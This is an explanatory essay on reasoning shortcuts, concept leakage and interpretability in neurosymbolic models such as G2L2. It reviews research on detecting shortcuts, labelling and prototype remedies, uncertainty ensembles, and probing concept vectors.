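Researchers can check whether a task has shortcuts before training a model. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats this check as a puzzle in which the symbols are the unknowns and the training answers are the clues. The task has no shortcuts if the puzzle has only one solution.

In one of their examples, four symbols stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, one digit each. The clues are that the first and fourth symbols add up to 3, and so do the second and third. Eight assignments satisfy both clues. If someone reveals that the first symbol is 0, the fourth must be 3, and two assignments remain. Revealing the second symbol also determines the third. Two labels are enough to exclude the seven wrong assignments because each label also determines another symbol.

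If swapping two symbols changes no answer, the task has a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues show that a task can have a shortcut even when every such swap changes an answer. For example, three symbols might stand for 0, 1 and 2, where each symbol after the first must be one more than the one before it, and 0 follows 2. The intended order 0, 1, 2 fits, but so do 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1. Swapping any two symbols breaks this rule, so someone who checked only swaps would wrongly conclude that the task had no shortcut.

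No simple test of this kind is likely to work for every task. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, a "no" answer has a short proof. Here, that proof is one alternative meaning that fits all the answers, whereas a "yes" requires ruling out every alternative. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in coNP, and no known method solves such problems quickly in all cases. Counting the shortcuts is harder still (#P-complete), and finding the smallest set of extra clues from a given list that removes them is NP-hard.

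These results concern the worst case, and particular tasks can be easy. Takemura and colleagues ran their checker on eight benchmark tasks with up to 21 symbols, and it took about half a second or less on each. When different symbols had to have different meanings, two tasks had no shortcuts, a CLEVR-style task had 5,759, and both driving tasks reached the search limit of 10,000. For the driving and CLEVR-style tasks, they gave the checker only two to eight artificial examples, so the full training data could rule out many of the shortcuts it found.

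The method would need changes before it could be applied to G2L2. The analysis covers tasks with explicit rules, but G2L2 learns which program each word has, so a checker would have to consider alternative lexicon entries as well as alternative concepts. The requirement that different symbols have different meanings is also wrong for this lexicon, which has separate concepts for the synonyms "shiny" and "metallic".

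### How questions pin down a word

G2L2's training data constrain its symbols much more tightly than a "stop" or "go" label does. The driving data never include the words "pedestrian" and "red light", so nothing connects either name with one kind of image rather than the other. CLEVR's questions do include the words that name its symbols, so if G2L2 swapped the vectors for SHINY and RED, it would miscount the shiny cubes in every picture with a different number of red ones.

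A swap could persist only if the questions never distinguished between the two words. Suppose "shiny" and "red" occurred only together, as in "shiny red cube". The program filters by one concept and then the other, and the order makes no difference because G2L2 multiplies the scores. The two vectors could then change places, like the car's symbols. RED could also come to pick out things that are both red and shiny, while SHINY lets everything through. A few questions about red cubes and about shiny cubes would rule out both errors. Questions therefore determine a word's meaning best when they use it with different nouns, with and without other adjectives, and about pictures in which those differences change the answer.

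Answers also vary in how much they reveal. If a picture has five cubes and two are shiny, the answer "2" doesn't show which two. An answer of "0" shows that none of the five is shiny. If the picture has only one cube, the answer labels that cube. Marconato and colleagues describe a similar effect in a task where the answer is the larger of two digits. An answer of 0 means both digits are 0, but many pairs give an answer of 9.

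Some answers name a concept directly. If the model finds the right cube and interprets "colour" correctly, the answer "red" to "What colour is the cube?" is as useful as a label saying that the cube is red. If the vectors for RED and BLUE were swapped, the model would answer "blue". Concept words that occur as answers are therefore harder to misground than any symbol in the driving example. But CLEVR's answers to questions about material are "metal" and "rubber", so they directly help ground the concepts for those two words. They help ground SHINY only indirectly, by training the model to encode material in its object vectors.

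G2L2 also compares a word's vector with each object separately, which the theory suggests helps a great deal. Marconato and colleagues consider a task with two binary symbols, where the answer is whether the two differ. A network that reads both symbols together has 15 shortcuts. If it must read each symbol separately and in the same way, it has one, which swaps 0 and 1. G2L2 doesn't fully meet this condition, because each object's vector includes features of the whole picture.

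None of this research tested G2L2. Bortolotti and colleagues trained other models on other tasks, and Takemura and colleagues analysed the tasks themselves rather than any trained model. Marconato and colleagues concentrate on four designs with fixed rules and consider it plausible that shortcuts affect many other designs. Even without further experiments, it follows that training G2L2 on answers can't favour the intended meaning over another that produces the same scores and answers on all the training data. Experiments would be needed to find out how often G2L2 learns such an unintended meaning.

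In CLEVR, a model can probably learn few wrong word meanings and still answer correctly. A computer generates the pictures and questions and combines shapes, colours and materials freely, so "shiny" describes spheres and cylinders as well as cubes. A SHINY vector that failed on spheres would cause errors in many questions, and G2L2 makes few errors. Questions written by people about photographs would be less varied. "Blond", for example, almost always describes hair. A model could learn a BLOND vector that also picks out yellow cars, and it might never be tested on a question that revealed the mistake.

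## What makes symbols match their names, and at what cost?

Some trained systems reach correct answers through wrong symbols, even on ordinary benchmarks. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein and colleagues compared two ways of supplying a program with symbols. Scallop trains a neural network through the program, with only the final answers as labels. The alternative, which they call neuro-symbolic prompting, prompts a foundation model (a large model already trained on very broad data) to name the symbols, without further training, and then runs the program on them.

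They picked out the problems that Scallop answered correctly and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a program, answered wrongly. They then checked how often Scallop had found the true symbols:

| Task | Share of these cases with the true symbols |
|---|---|
| Questions about CLEVR pictures | 0.14 |
| Naming a plant from a photograph of its leaf | 0.16 |
| Working out family relations from a text | 0.00 |

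The selection leaves out every problem that both systems got right, so these figures are not general error rates. Gemini answered 76.5% of the CLEVR questions correctly, so the selected cases are at most 23.5% of the total. On leaves, Scallop was right 81% of the time and Gemini 41%, so the selected cases must be between 41% and 60% of the images.

The selection also favours wrong symbols. If Gemini finds the true symbols and the program still gives a wrong answer, Scallop can reach the right answer only with false ones. In one example, Gemini correctly extracted the relations from a text about a family, but the program couldn't deduce the answer from them. Scallop reached the right answer by adding a made-up fact, that Benjamin is the son of Timothy. Stein and colleagues call this symbol hallucination, a term that covers both reasoning shortcuts and cases like this one, where the program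 is faulty.

The leaf figure depends on human judgement because the images have no labels for margin (the leaf's edge), shape or texture, the features that the program uses. For each feature, the researchers took 15 leaves on which the two systems disagreed and asked ten people whether Scallop's label was right. The raters rejected 58.8% of its margin labels, 60.0% of its shape labels and 46.7% of its texture labels. The overall figure of 0.16 is apparently the product of the shares they accepted for margin and shape (0.412 × 0.400).

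The raters often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32 for margin, 0.34 for shape and 0.05 for texture. The raters didn't need botanical training, and they spent about eight seconds on each question. Some features are also hard to see in a photograph. One folded leaf looked oblong, but Scallop called it elliptical, which is correct for the species. The study is therefore better evidence that people would not see the labelled features in the pictures than that the labels are botanically wrong.

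### Labelling the symbols

The most direct remedy is concept supervision. People label the symbols in some of the training examples, and training penalises wrong symbols as well as wrong answers. For G2L2, people would mark which objects are shiny.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) proves that labels covering every concept in every possible combination rule out all but the intended reading. Labelling every combination is rarely practical, since 20 yes-or-no concepts have about a million. With fewer labels, a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and misread the others. A network that processes each object separately needs fewer labels, because it applies what it learns from one object to the rest.

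The same paper tests models that learn to read handwritten digits from the sums of pairs. Each model sees only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. It can therefore confuse even digits with odd ones and still get every sum right. One system, Semantic Loss, had an F1 score of 0.99 for the sums and 0.00 for the digits.

The researchers tried labelling every 4 and every 9, as well as two additions to training that need no labels. Entropy regularisation rewards the model for using all its symbols about equally often. Reconstruction trains a second network to redraw the image from the symbols and a record of style, such as handwriting. If the model maps both 2 and 3 to "1", the second network lacks the information to draw the right digit.

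Reconstruction would remove some wrong meanings of SHINY but not all. In the earlier example, where "shiny" describes only cubes in training, three wrong meanings fit the answers. "Shiny cubes only" and "shiny cubes and all spheres" both give shiny and dull spheres the same symbols, so the second network couldn't redraw them correctly unless another symbol recorded the difference. "Shiny cubes and dull spheres" gives them different symbols, so reconstruction wouldn't remove it. Reconstruction would also be harder with photographs, since a pedestrian in a street scene is much harder to redraw than a digit.

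Contrastive learning also discourages merging and is easier to train. The model must give two altered copies of an image the same symbols, and give different images different symbols. But the alterations must not change the image's meaning. Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, and mirroring a picture would teach G2L2 the wrong meaning of "left". Marconato and colleagues mark contrastive learning as untested against shortcuts on all the benchmarks in their table of remedies.

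Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a small number of labels in a different way. For each concept, they average the vectors of a few labelled examples to get a prototype. The model then classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype:

p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ_k exp(−‖z − m_k‖²)

Here z is the vector for image x, m_c is the prototype for concept c, and the sum is over all competing concepts. If there are only two concepts, and the squared distances from z to their prototypes are 1 and 4, the nearer concept gets a probability of about 95%. G2L2 also compares an object's vector with a concept's vector, but training can move its vector for SHINY anywhere consistent with the training answers, whereas a prototype is always the average of its labelled examples.

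They repeated the test with 16 pairs of digits on three systems that train networks through logical rules. The scores are F1 for the digits:

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
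| Reconstruction, entropy and labels | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

None of the three older remedies was enough by itself. Entropy and labels together worked well on two of the systems, but only prototypes worked on all three, and they needed just ten labelled images. Those labels alone weren't enough, since ordinary networks pretrained on the same ten images and more than 150 altered copies scored only 0.39 to 0.55. On a second task with simple coloured shapes, however, that kind of pretraining did nearly as well as prototypes.

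Prototypes work less well when some concepts have no labelled example. On the coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 with one unlabelled concept and to 0.42 with two. The method also assumes that images of the same concept have vectors close together. A single shiny cube would be a poor prototype for "shiny", because the vector of a cube that isn't shiny could also be close to it.

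Real driving images were much harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 of them for 21 concepts, 2,646 labels in all, but DeepProbLog's score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16. Marconato and colleagues likewise list ordinary concept supervision as successful on digits, coloured shapes and CLEVR, but not on driving images.

### Adding tasks and rules

Training on several tasks that share the same symbols can replace symbol labels. In an experiment from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, the same three systems learned digits from sums, from products, or from both:

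| Training task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Products | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

G2L2's varied questions have a similar effect, but somebody has to find tasks that distinguish the right symbols and then collect answers for them.

The experiments also support the theory that reading each object separately prevents many shortcuts. The researchers trained models on sums of two digits, this time with every pair, and examined 30 nearly perfect models for each system. Between 83% and 100% of the models that read both digits together had learned a shortcut, compared with none of those that read the digits separately. This is encouraging for G2L2, which also works object by object. Separate reading doesn't prevent every shortcut, however, since the systems that failed on the 16 pairs also read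 their digits separately.

In all these experiments, the designers supplied the correct rules. Marconato and colleagues warn that when a model also learns its rules, symbol labels and extra tasks help but are not enough. The model may recognise every concept and still combine them wrongly. G2L2 learns its lexicon entries, so labelling the shiny objects would not guarantee a correct entry for "shiny".

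Another approach changes how a system passes errors from its rules to its symbols. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, write the rules as a matrix. Each row is a rule, and each column is a specific statement, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3", or its negation. When the network's output breaks a rule, the error goes directly to the statements in that rule.

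They first tested this by removing the labels from every 6 and adding a rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6, by never classifying a rotated image as a 9. Five of the six other rule-based systems did roughly this and recognised between 0% and 8% of the 6s. The matrix method recognised 92.3%, and an older system, DeepStochLog, recognised 97.7%. When the 9s were unlabelled instead, the matrix method recognised 65.6% of them and DeepStochLog recognised 96.2%.

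The second test used only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Three readings of the digits 0 to 4 fit these sums, and the matrix method recognised 41.1% of the digits, about the score of a model that reads every 0 and 1 correctly and every other digit wrongly. Adding the sums 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 raised this to 99.5%.

The improvement came from new information. Since 0 + 0 = 0 already fixes the reading of 0, the sum 0 + 2 = 2 is in effect a label for the digit 2. That sum is enough to determine all five digits, because 2 + 3 then fixes 3 and 2 + 4 fixes 4. Yet the matrix method scored only 68.3% with it, while another system, NeurASP, scored 97.4%. Training can therefore miss the intended meaning even when it is the only one consistent with the data. Takemura and Inoue tested only handwritten digits and simple rules without variables, so their results may not apply to a lexicon like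 G2L2's.

### Marking what the data cannot decide

If more labels or tasks aren't available, the model can at least indicate which symbols are uncertain, but most models don't. For example, the self-driving car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights can report a red light with complete confidence.

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) instead aims for models that are confident about a symbol only if the training data determine its meaning. For a pedestrian or a red light, the car would give PEDESTRIAN and RED LIGHT a probability of 0.5 each, but it would still be confident about green lights.

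BEARS does this with an ensemble, a group of networks trained one after another whose outputs are averaged. Each network must give correct answers, and training also rewards it for choosing different symbols from the earlier networks. One network might read both pedestrians and red lights as RED LIGHT, and the next might read both as PEDESTRIAN, so their average is 0.5 for each symbol. The networks have to agree on green lights, because misreading them would lead to wrong answers. Five to ten networks were enough in the experiments, but training time grows in proportion to the number of networks.

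A single network usually can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because it gives each symbol a separate probability. Marconato and colleagues give an example with two symbols that can each be 0 or 1, where the answer is whether they differ. Suppose the answer is "yes" and the data can't distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1). The model should give each of these pairs a probability of 0.5. With separate probabilities, each symbol would have a 0.5 chance of being 1, so (0, 0) and (1, 1) would get 0.25 each. Half of the probability would go to the wrong answer, and training would push the network toward one pair. G2L2 has the same limitation. It gives every object its own score for SHINY, so it can't represent "one of these two is shiny, but not both".

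To express such alternatives, a model needs a joint distribution, which gives a probability to each combination of symbols. NeSyDM gets one from a single diffusion model instead of an ensemble. The diffusion model starts with all the symbols hidden and fills them in gradually, based on those already filled in. If it has filled in 1 for one symbol, it can then fill in 0 for the other.

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, compared these methods on a small task. A network sees a digit from 0 to 5, but its training answers reveal only whether the digit is 0, is 1 or 2, or is 3, 4 or 5. It can learn to recognise 0, but nothing in the answers separates the digits within the other two groups. The calibration error measures the gap between the network's confidence and how often it is right:

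| Method | Correct groups | Calibration error for digits 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.996 | 0.588 |
| BEARS, five networks | 0.997 | 0.102 |
| NeSyDM | 0.993 | 0.049 |
| NeSyDM, trained ten times as long | 0.997 | 0.021 |
| Averaging over exchanges | 0.996 | 0.013 |

The ordinary network put the digits into the right groups but was confidently wrong about which digit it saw. The paper's method corrects this overconfidence after training by averaging the network's probabilities over every exchange of digits that leaves the answers unchanged. If the network gives 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, each ends up with one third. The researchers gave the method the correct exchanges, which they could read off the fixed rule. Finding the right exchanges would be harder for G2L2 because it learns its programs.

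Too much pressure to disagree can also reduce accuracy. With a more aggressive setting, the BEARS ensemble grouped only 67.8% of the digits correctly.

A reader who sees RED LIGHT and PEDESTRIAN at 0.5 each knows that the car stopped for one of the two but can't tell from the trace which one. They would know not to use either symbol in the ambulance, where the difference matters. In a lexicon, they might learn that SHINY is reliable for cubes but uncertain for spheres. BEARS also uses its uncertainty to choose the examples where human labels would help most. The same strategy fails with ordinary networks because they assign high confidence to their wrong symbols.

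However, a score of 0.5 can also mean that the picture is too dark. Comparing the scores of the individual networks in an ensemble helps identify the cause. If the networks give confident but conflicting scores, the training data probably leave the meaning ambiguous. If they all score near 0.5, the picture may be the problem.

Developers can run a simpler version of this check by training the same model several times. If two of the trained models always answer correctly but disagree about which spheres are shiny, at least one has learned the wrong meaning of "shiny". Agreement is weaker evidence that the meanings are right, since both models may have learned the same shortcut.

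### Taking symbols from a foundation model

Stein and colleagues recommend replacing the trained perception network with a prompted foundation model. Since this model isn't trained on the program's answers, it can't learn symbols that merely happen to produce them. They compared answers on five tasks:

| Task | Best trained system | Best prompted model with a program |
|---|---|---|
| Family relations | 0.40 | 0.79 |
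| CLEVR questions | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Handwritten arithmetic | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Plant from its leaf | 0.82 | 0.51 |

The prompted models scored higher on two tasks and lower on three. These scores measure answers, so they are only indirect evidence about symbols. The direct comparison of symbols covers only problems that Gemini got wrong, with no matching check on problems that Gemini got right and Scallop got wrong. The claim that foundation models produce more accurate symbols is plausible, but this study doesn't test it across a whole dataset.

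Some of the trained systems' lead may come from memorising quirks of the data. In one sum, the last digit looked like a 1 and Gemini read it as a 1, but Scallop read it as a 2, which matched the dataset's label. Adding slight noise to the images reduced accuracy on handwritten arithmetic by 21 percentage points for the trained system and by 6 for the prompted one.

The foundation models in this comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better on the digits. The leaf task has a different problem, because its program follows a botanical database and may need to know whether an edge is smooth or finely toothed when the photograph doesn't show it clearly. A model that describes only what is visible will then give the program the wrong input.

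The meaning a foundation model has learned for a word may also differ from the one the program's designers intended. Marconato and colleagues point to evidence that such models misidentify some basic visual concepts, so using them to label training data cheaply could introduce many errors. Stein and colleagues found symbol hallucination in Scallop, the trained system, although Marconato and colleagues describe it as a fault of prompted models.

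### What the labels cost

One of the main attractions of these models is that they can learn without symbol labels. Stein and colleagues list "less supervision" among the benefits of neuro-symbolic training. Concept supervision removes part of that advantage. The loss is small on CLEVR because the software that draws the pictures also records every object's properties, but people would have to label photographs themselves.

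In G2L2, the model is supposed to learn for itself that "shiny" names a property of objects and not a relation or an attribute, and labels for SHINY would also reveal this. Developers could avoid the problem by asking about pictures with a single sphere, but someone would still have to decide whether each sphere was shiny, which is the same work as labelling it.

Developers who train without symbol labels still need some to check the result, because the usual measures of whether symbols are correct all compare them with people's labels. The labeled set for this check can be much smaller than a training set. Suppose someone labels 100 randomly chosen objects and SHINY is right about all of them. A model that was wrong about 3% of objects would pass this test only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true error rate on similar objects is probably below 3%. But a random sample may contain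 few or no unusual combinations, such as shiny spheres in a collection where nearly everything shiny is a cube. The person checking has to seek those out, because training is least likely to correct a wrong meaning where examples are rare.

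## What stays hidden in the vectors and probabilities?

Suppose a trained copy of G2L2 has passed every check so far. Filter and count do what they are named for, and SHINY has picked out the shiny objects in a large labelled sample. A person who reads λx.filter(x, SHINY) then correctly understands what the word "shiny" does. They still don't know how the model recognises a shiny object, so they can't predict when it will fail to.

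### What makes a concept respond

SHINY's vector affects an answer only through its inner product with each object's vector, which is a sum over unnamed dimensions. A score of 0.9 for a metal cube might come mostly from the bright highlight on its surface, from reflections of nearby objects, or from both. If the two always occur together in the pictures, a labelled test can't show which one the vector relies on. But a vector that relied on highlights could miss a polished cube in dim, even light.

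Researchers have measured this kind of problem in concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first score a list of named concepts, usually learned from labels, and then predict a class from the scores. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, studied models that identify 200 bird species from photographs, using concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. They built one model in which each concept score depends on a single small patch of the photograph, so they could see which patch produced it.

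This model matched 90% of the concept labels. Its scores for head concepts peaked near the bird's head in 80% of cases, but those for body concepts peaked near the body in only 18%. It mostly used the head to judge the body, wings and tail, because all photographs of a species had the same labels and the head is a good guide to the species. When the researchers trained the model on labels made for each photograph, its scores peaked near the right part in 46% of cases for body concepts, but still only 8% for tail concepts.

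They also blurred the body part that each concept refers to and measured how much the concept's score changed. In a concept embedding model (CEM), which passes a whole vector for each concept to its final layer, the scores fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring a random region lowered them by half as much. But blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so the concept scores gave little sign of how much the prediction depended on that part.

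*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six concept bottleneck models using heatmaps that estimate which pixels influenced each concept's score. On a dataset with small object parts, only 5% to 10% of the influence fell on the part the concept named, although most of the models had a concept accuracy of at least 96%. These percentages are rough. Two heatmap methods gave 28% and 65% for the same model on bird photographs, and a blurry heatmap always spills over the edges of a small part.

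G2L2 has an advantage on CLEVR because the dataset combines materials freely with shapes and colours, whereas birds' heads and wings vary together by species. But G2L2's object vectors also include information from the rest of the picture, so even a correct score for SHINY could depend on something outside the object.

### Arithmetic that the program does not show

A program's text also doesn't show how the model combines its scores. In the earlier three-object trace, the same program counts 0.97 shiny cubes when the model multiplies the scores, as G2L2 does, and 1.1 when it takes their minimum, as NS-CL does.

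Here the two totals are close, but the choice between taking the minimum and multiplying can also reverse an answer. Suppose the only likely match in a picture scores 0.7 for SHINY and 0.7 for METALLIC, and the question is whether there is a shiny metallic thing. If the existence test returns the highest score in the set, as it does in NS-CL, taking the minimum gives 0.7, or "probably yes", while multiplying gives 0.49, or "probably no". If the question asked only about a shiny thing, both rules would give 0.7.

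Neither rule suits every pair of concepts. Multiplication gives the right probability when two properties are independent, as shape and material are in CLEVR. The minimum is right when one property always comes with the other, as with "shiny" and "metallic". The rules for "or" have the same problem, except that the one based on multiplication now gives the higher score. If "shiny" and "metallic" each score 0.4, G2L2's rule for combining sets gives "shiny or metallic" a score of 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, while NS-CL takes the larger of the two scores, which is 0.4.

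Adding up scores also hides information, since twenty objects with scores of 0.05 give the same count as one object with a score of 1. If those twenty scores are independent probabilities, there is a 36% chance that none of the objects belongs to the set, a 38% chance that exactly one does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. Readers could see where the count came from if the trace printed every score, but a trace that lists only the likely members would show an empty set followed by a count of one.

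When G2L2 averages competing parses during training, the individual parses can be lost. For SCAN, it stores a sequence as the probability of each length and, for each length, the probability of each action at each position. Suppose the model hasn't yet learned whether "and" puts the phrase on its left first or second. "Jump and run" then means JUMP RUN or RUN JUMP with equal probability. The stored average gives JUMP and RUN a 50% chance each at both positions. An equal mixture of JUMP JUMP and RUN RUN would produce the same average, so nobody could recover the two parses from it.

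### Scores that carry extra information

A soft score can also carry more information to later parts of a model than its name suggests, which researchers call concept leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", on a set of images with no fours or fives, so the correct label was always "no". A second network then learned to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The labels contain no information about whether a digit is odd or even, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

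The first network had never been trained to tell odd from even, so nothing in its training rewarded hiding that information in its scores. But its exact "is 4" score still depended on how much a digit looked like a four. That score was strongly correlated (−0.72) with the main way in which the images varied, and that variation alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. The images included no fours, but a person who saw the final network use "is 4" might conclude that being a four mattered.

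Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed a measure of leakage for each concept:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Here, y is the final answer, cᵢ is the true value of concept i, and ĉᵢ is the model's score for it. I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. The measure is zero if the score contains no more information about the answer than the true concept does.

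Accuracy may not reveal leakage at all. Parisini and colleagues compared two models whose accuracy on pictures of simple shapes was 1.000 for both concepts and classes. They then replaced the models' concept scores with the true values. One model did as well as a final layer trained on the true values, but the other scored 67 percentage points lower because its final layer depended on the exact scores, such as whether a "yes" was 0.8 or 0.95.

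Leakage can account for most of a model's performance. One dataset in Alshami and colleagues' comparison has 158 object classes but labels for only 40 parts. A classifier given the correct part labels identifies about 12% of the objects. Models with soft scores identified 71% to 75%, so most of their success came from information not in the labels. Models that rounded each concept to yes or no had almost no leakage, but they identified only 9% or 10% of the objects.

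A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one model had a leakage score of 0.0017, while three others scored between 0.05 and 0.11. Its score was the lowest because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model limited to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values, and penalised it for wrong answers when it was given the correct concepts. It reached 73% accuracy, compared with 48% for a model without leakage, and the two recognised the named concepts about equally well. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs it weighted most heavily for each species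 were also in the top five for the model without leakage.

This is good evidence that people can correct a model through its concepts despite leakage, but weaker evidence that they can interpret the model, because the 25-percentage-point gain came from information outside the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts only partly explain such a model but considers a partial explanation worth having.

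### Do fixed operations prevent leakage?

In the digit experiment, a trained network extracted the hidden information from the scores. G2L2 has no such network between its concepts and its answers. Its filter operation can only multiply scores and its count operation can only add them, so neither can learn that 0.03 for "is 4" suggests an odd digit. This removes an important route for leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also reports less leakage when designers restrict which concepts can influence which answers.

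However, training can still put extra information into a score if that improves the answer. Suppose CUBE gives a shiny sphere a score of 0.2. The sphere can then add as much as 0.2 to the count of shiny cubes. Training can correct this by lowering either CUBE's score for the sphere or SHINY's. If it lowers SHINY's, that score carries some information about shape, and multiplying the two scores is enough to use it. Questions about shiny spheres favor a higher SHINY score, so the size of the effect depends on the mix of questions.

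Fixed operations could increase leakage when they can't express what a question requires. Parisini and colleagues tested models whose final layer was too simple for the task, and leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons. The missing calculation had moved into the concept scores. A comparison of heights could similarly end up inside a vector for TALLEST. They tested trained linear layers rather than operations like filter and count, so this is only indirect evidence about G2L2. G2L2 also learns without concept labels, and leakage in their tests was higher when training gave such labels little weight.

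One easy check would be to round every concept score in a trained G2L2 to 0 or 1 and rerun the test questions. If overall accuracy hardly changed, the answers would not depend much on the finer values. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the CEM's concept scores, a simple classifier's accuracy at identifying the species from them fell from 52% to 39%. Rounding can't remove every leak, though. If SHINY's score for a shiny sphere had fallen below 0.5, the rounded score would still depend on shape.

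### Following an answer back to the pixels

A program's trace stops at the concept scores, but an explanation can continue back to the image. Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, start from the rule and work backwards. At each stage, they look for a set of inputs that guarantees the result and would no longer do so if any input were removed.

In one example, a network reads six handwritten binary digits, and a rule checks whether the first three form a larger number than the last three. The numbers are 000 and 101, so the answer is "no". The leading digits are enough to explain this, because a three-digit binary number is at most 3 if it starts with 0 and at least 4 if it starts with 1. The method then finds pixels in the images of those two digits that force the network to read them as 0 and 1. As long as those pixels stay the same, changing any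 other pixel can't alter the answer.

The hardest test was a puzzle about the shortest path through a five-by-five grid with ghosts in some cells. On average, the rule needed only 18% of the cells to explain the path's length. The full explanations took about eight minutes each and contained 1,617 of the picture's 10,000 pixels. SHAP, a common method that estimates how much each input contributed, completed the pixel stage in about a second but without a guarantee. Applying SHAP to the whole system took more than 20 hours per explanation and highlighted pixels in every cell.

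These explanations are less objective than the guarantee makes them seem, because many different sets of pixels can force the same result. If the search tries to discard pixels from the top of the image first, most of those left will be near the bottom. Paul and colleagues therefore discard dark pixels and those near the edges first, which makes the explanations look better. The guarantee holds whatever order is used, but how the explanation looks depends partly on the order they chose.

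The method would be hard to use on G2L2. It requires a network that processes each input separately, and G2L2's network does not. The tests also used tiny networks, such as one for digits with two layers of ten units, whereas G2L2 processes images with a standard 34-layer network. Even a successful explanation would only list pixels that make SHINY respond. A person would still have to work out whether those pixels showed a highlight, a reflection or something else.

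### Probes and dictionaries of features

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal values. Saralajew and colleagues used probes to find out where the CEM stored information about species. A probe given only the concept scores identified 52% of the birds, while one given the internal concept vectors identified 69%, about the same as the model itself (68%). The vectors therefore contained a good deal of information about species that was missing from the scores a person would read.

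A similar test would suit G2L2. In CLEVR, an object's material is unrelated to its shape, so a probe given only the material would guess correctly among the three shapes about a third of the time. If a probe did better using SHINY's score alone, the score would contain information about shape. To find out whether the model uses that information, developers would also have to change the scores and check whether the answers changed.

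Probes can find only properties that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own dictionary of features and describes each vector as a sum of a few of them. This fits G2L2's arithmetic well. If object vector o is approximately the sum of features dₖ in amounts aₖ, its inner product with concept vector e becomes

⟨o, e⟩ ≈ Σₖ aₖ · ⟨dₖ, e⟩

The result is the sum of one contribution from each feature. As an invented example, a metal cube might get 1.4 from a feature for bright highlights, 1.0 from one for reflections and −0.2 from one for straight edges. These add up to 2.2, which gives a score of about 0.9. A reader could see that SHINY relies mostly on highlights and expect trouble in dim light. They could also see from the −0.2 that shape slightly affects the score.

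All this depends on whether people can tell what the features mean. Alshami and colleagues tested five models that discover their own concepts, three of them with sparse autoencoders. They checked whether each concept responded to similar-looking regions in different images, and the average similarity was low for all five. The model with the best average used a type of sparse autoencoder, but its concepts ranged from highly consistent to completely incoherent.

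It was also unclear how many of the features had a single meaning. By one measure, based on an AI model's descriptions of image regions, all five models had concepts that mixed many meanings. Alshami and colleagues thought this measure was unreliable because it contradicted earlier user studies, so they designed another based on visual similarity. By that measure, most concepts had a single meaning. This agrees with the user studies, but the agreement is only weak evidence that the new measure is reliable, because they introduced it to fix the earlier disagreement.

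These experiments used image classifiers, not a lexicon of word programs, and Mao and colleagues analysed G2L2's programs and parsing errors rather than its vectors. Anyone who built a dictionary of features for G2L2 would need to treat each feature's name as a guess, like the name SHINY. They could test a feature called "bright highlight" by editing the highlights out of a picture and checking whether the feature's activity and the score for SHINY both fall.

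## Do people understand or predict these models better?

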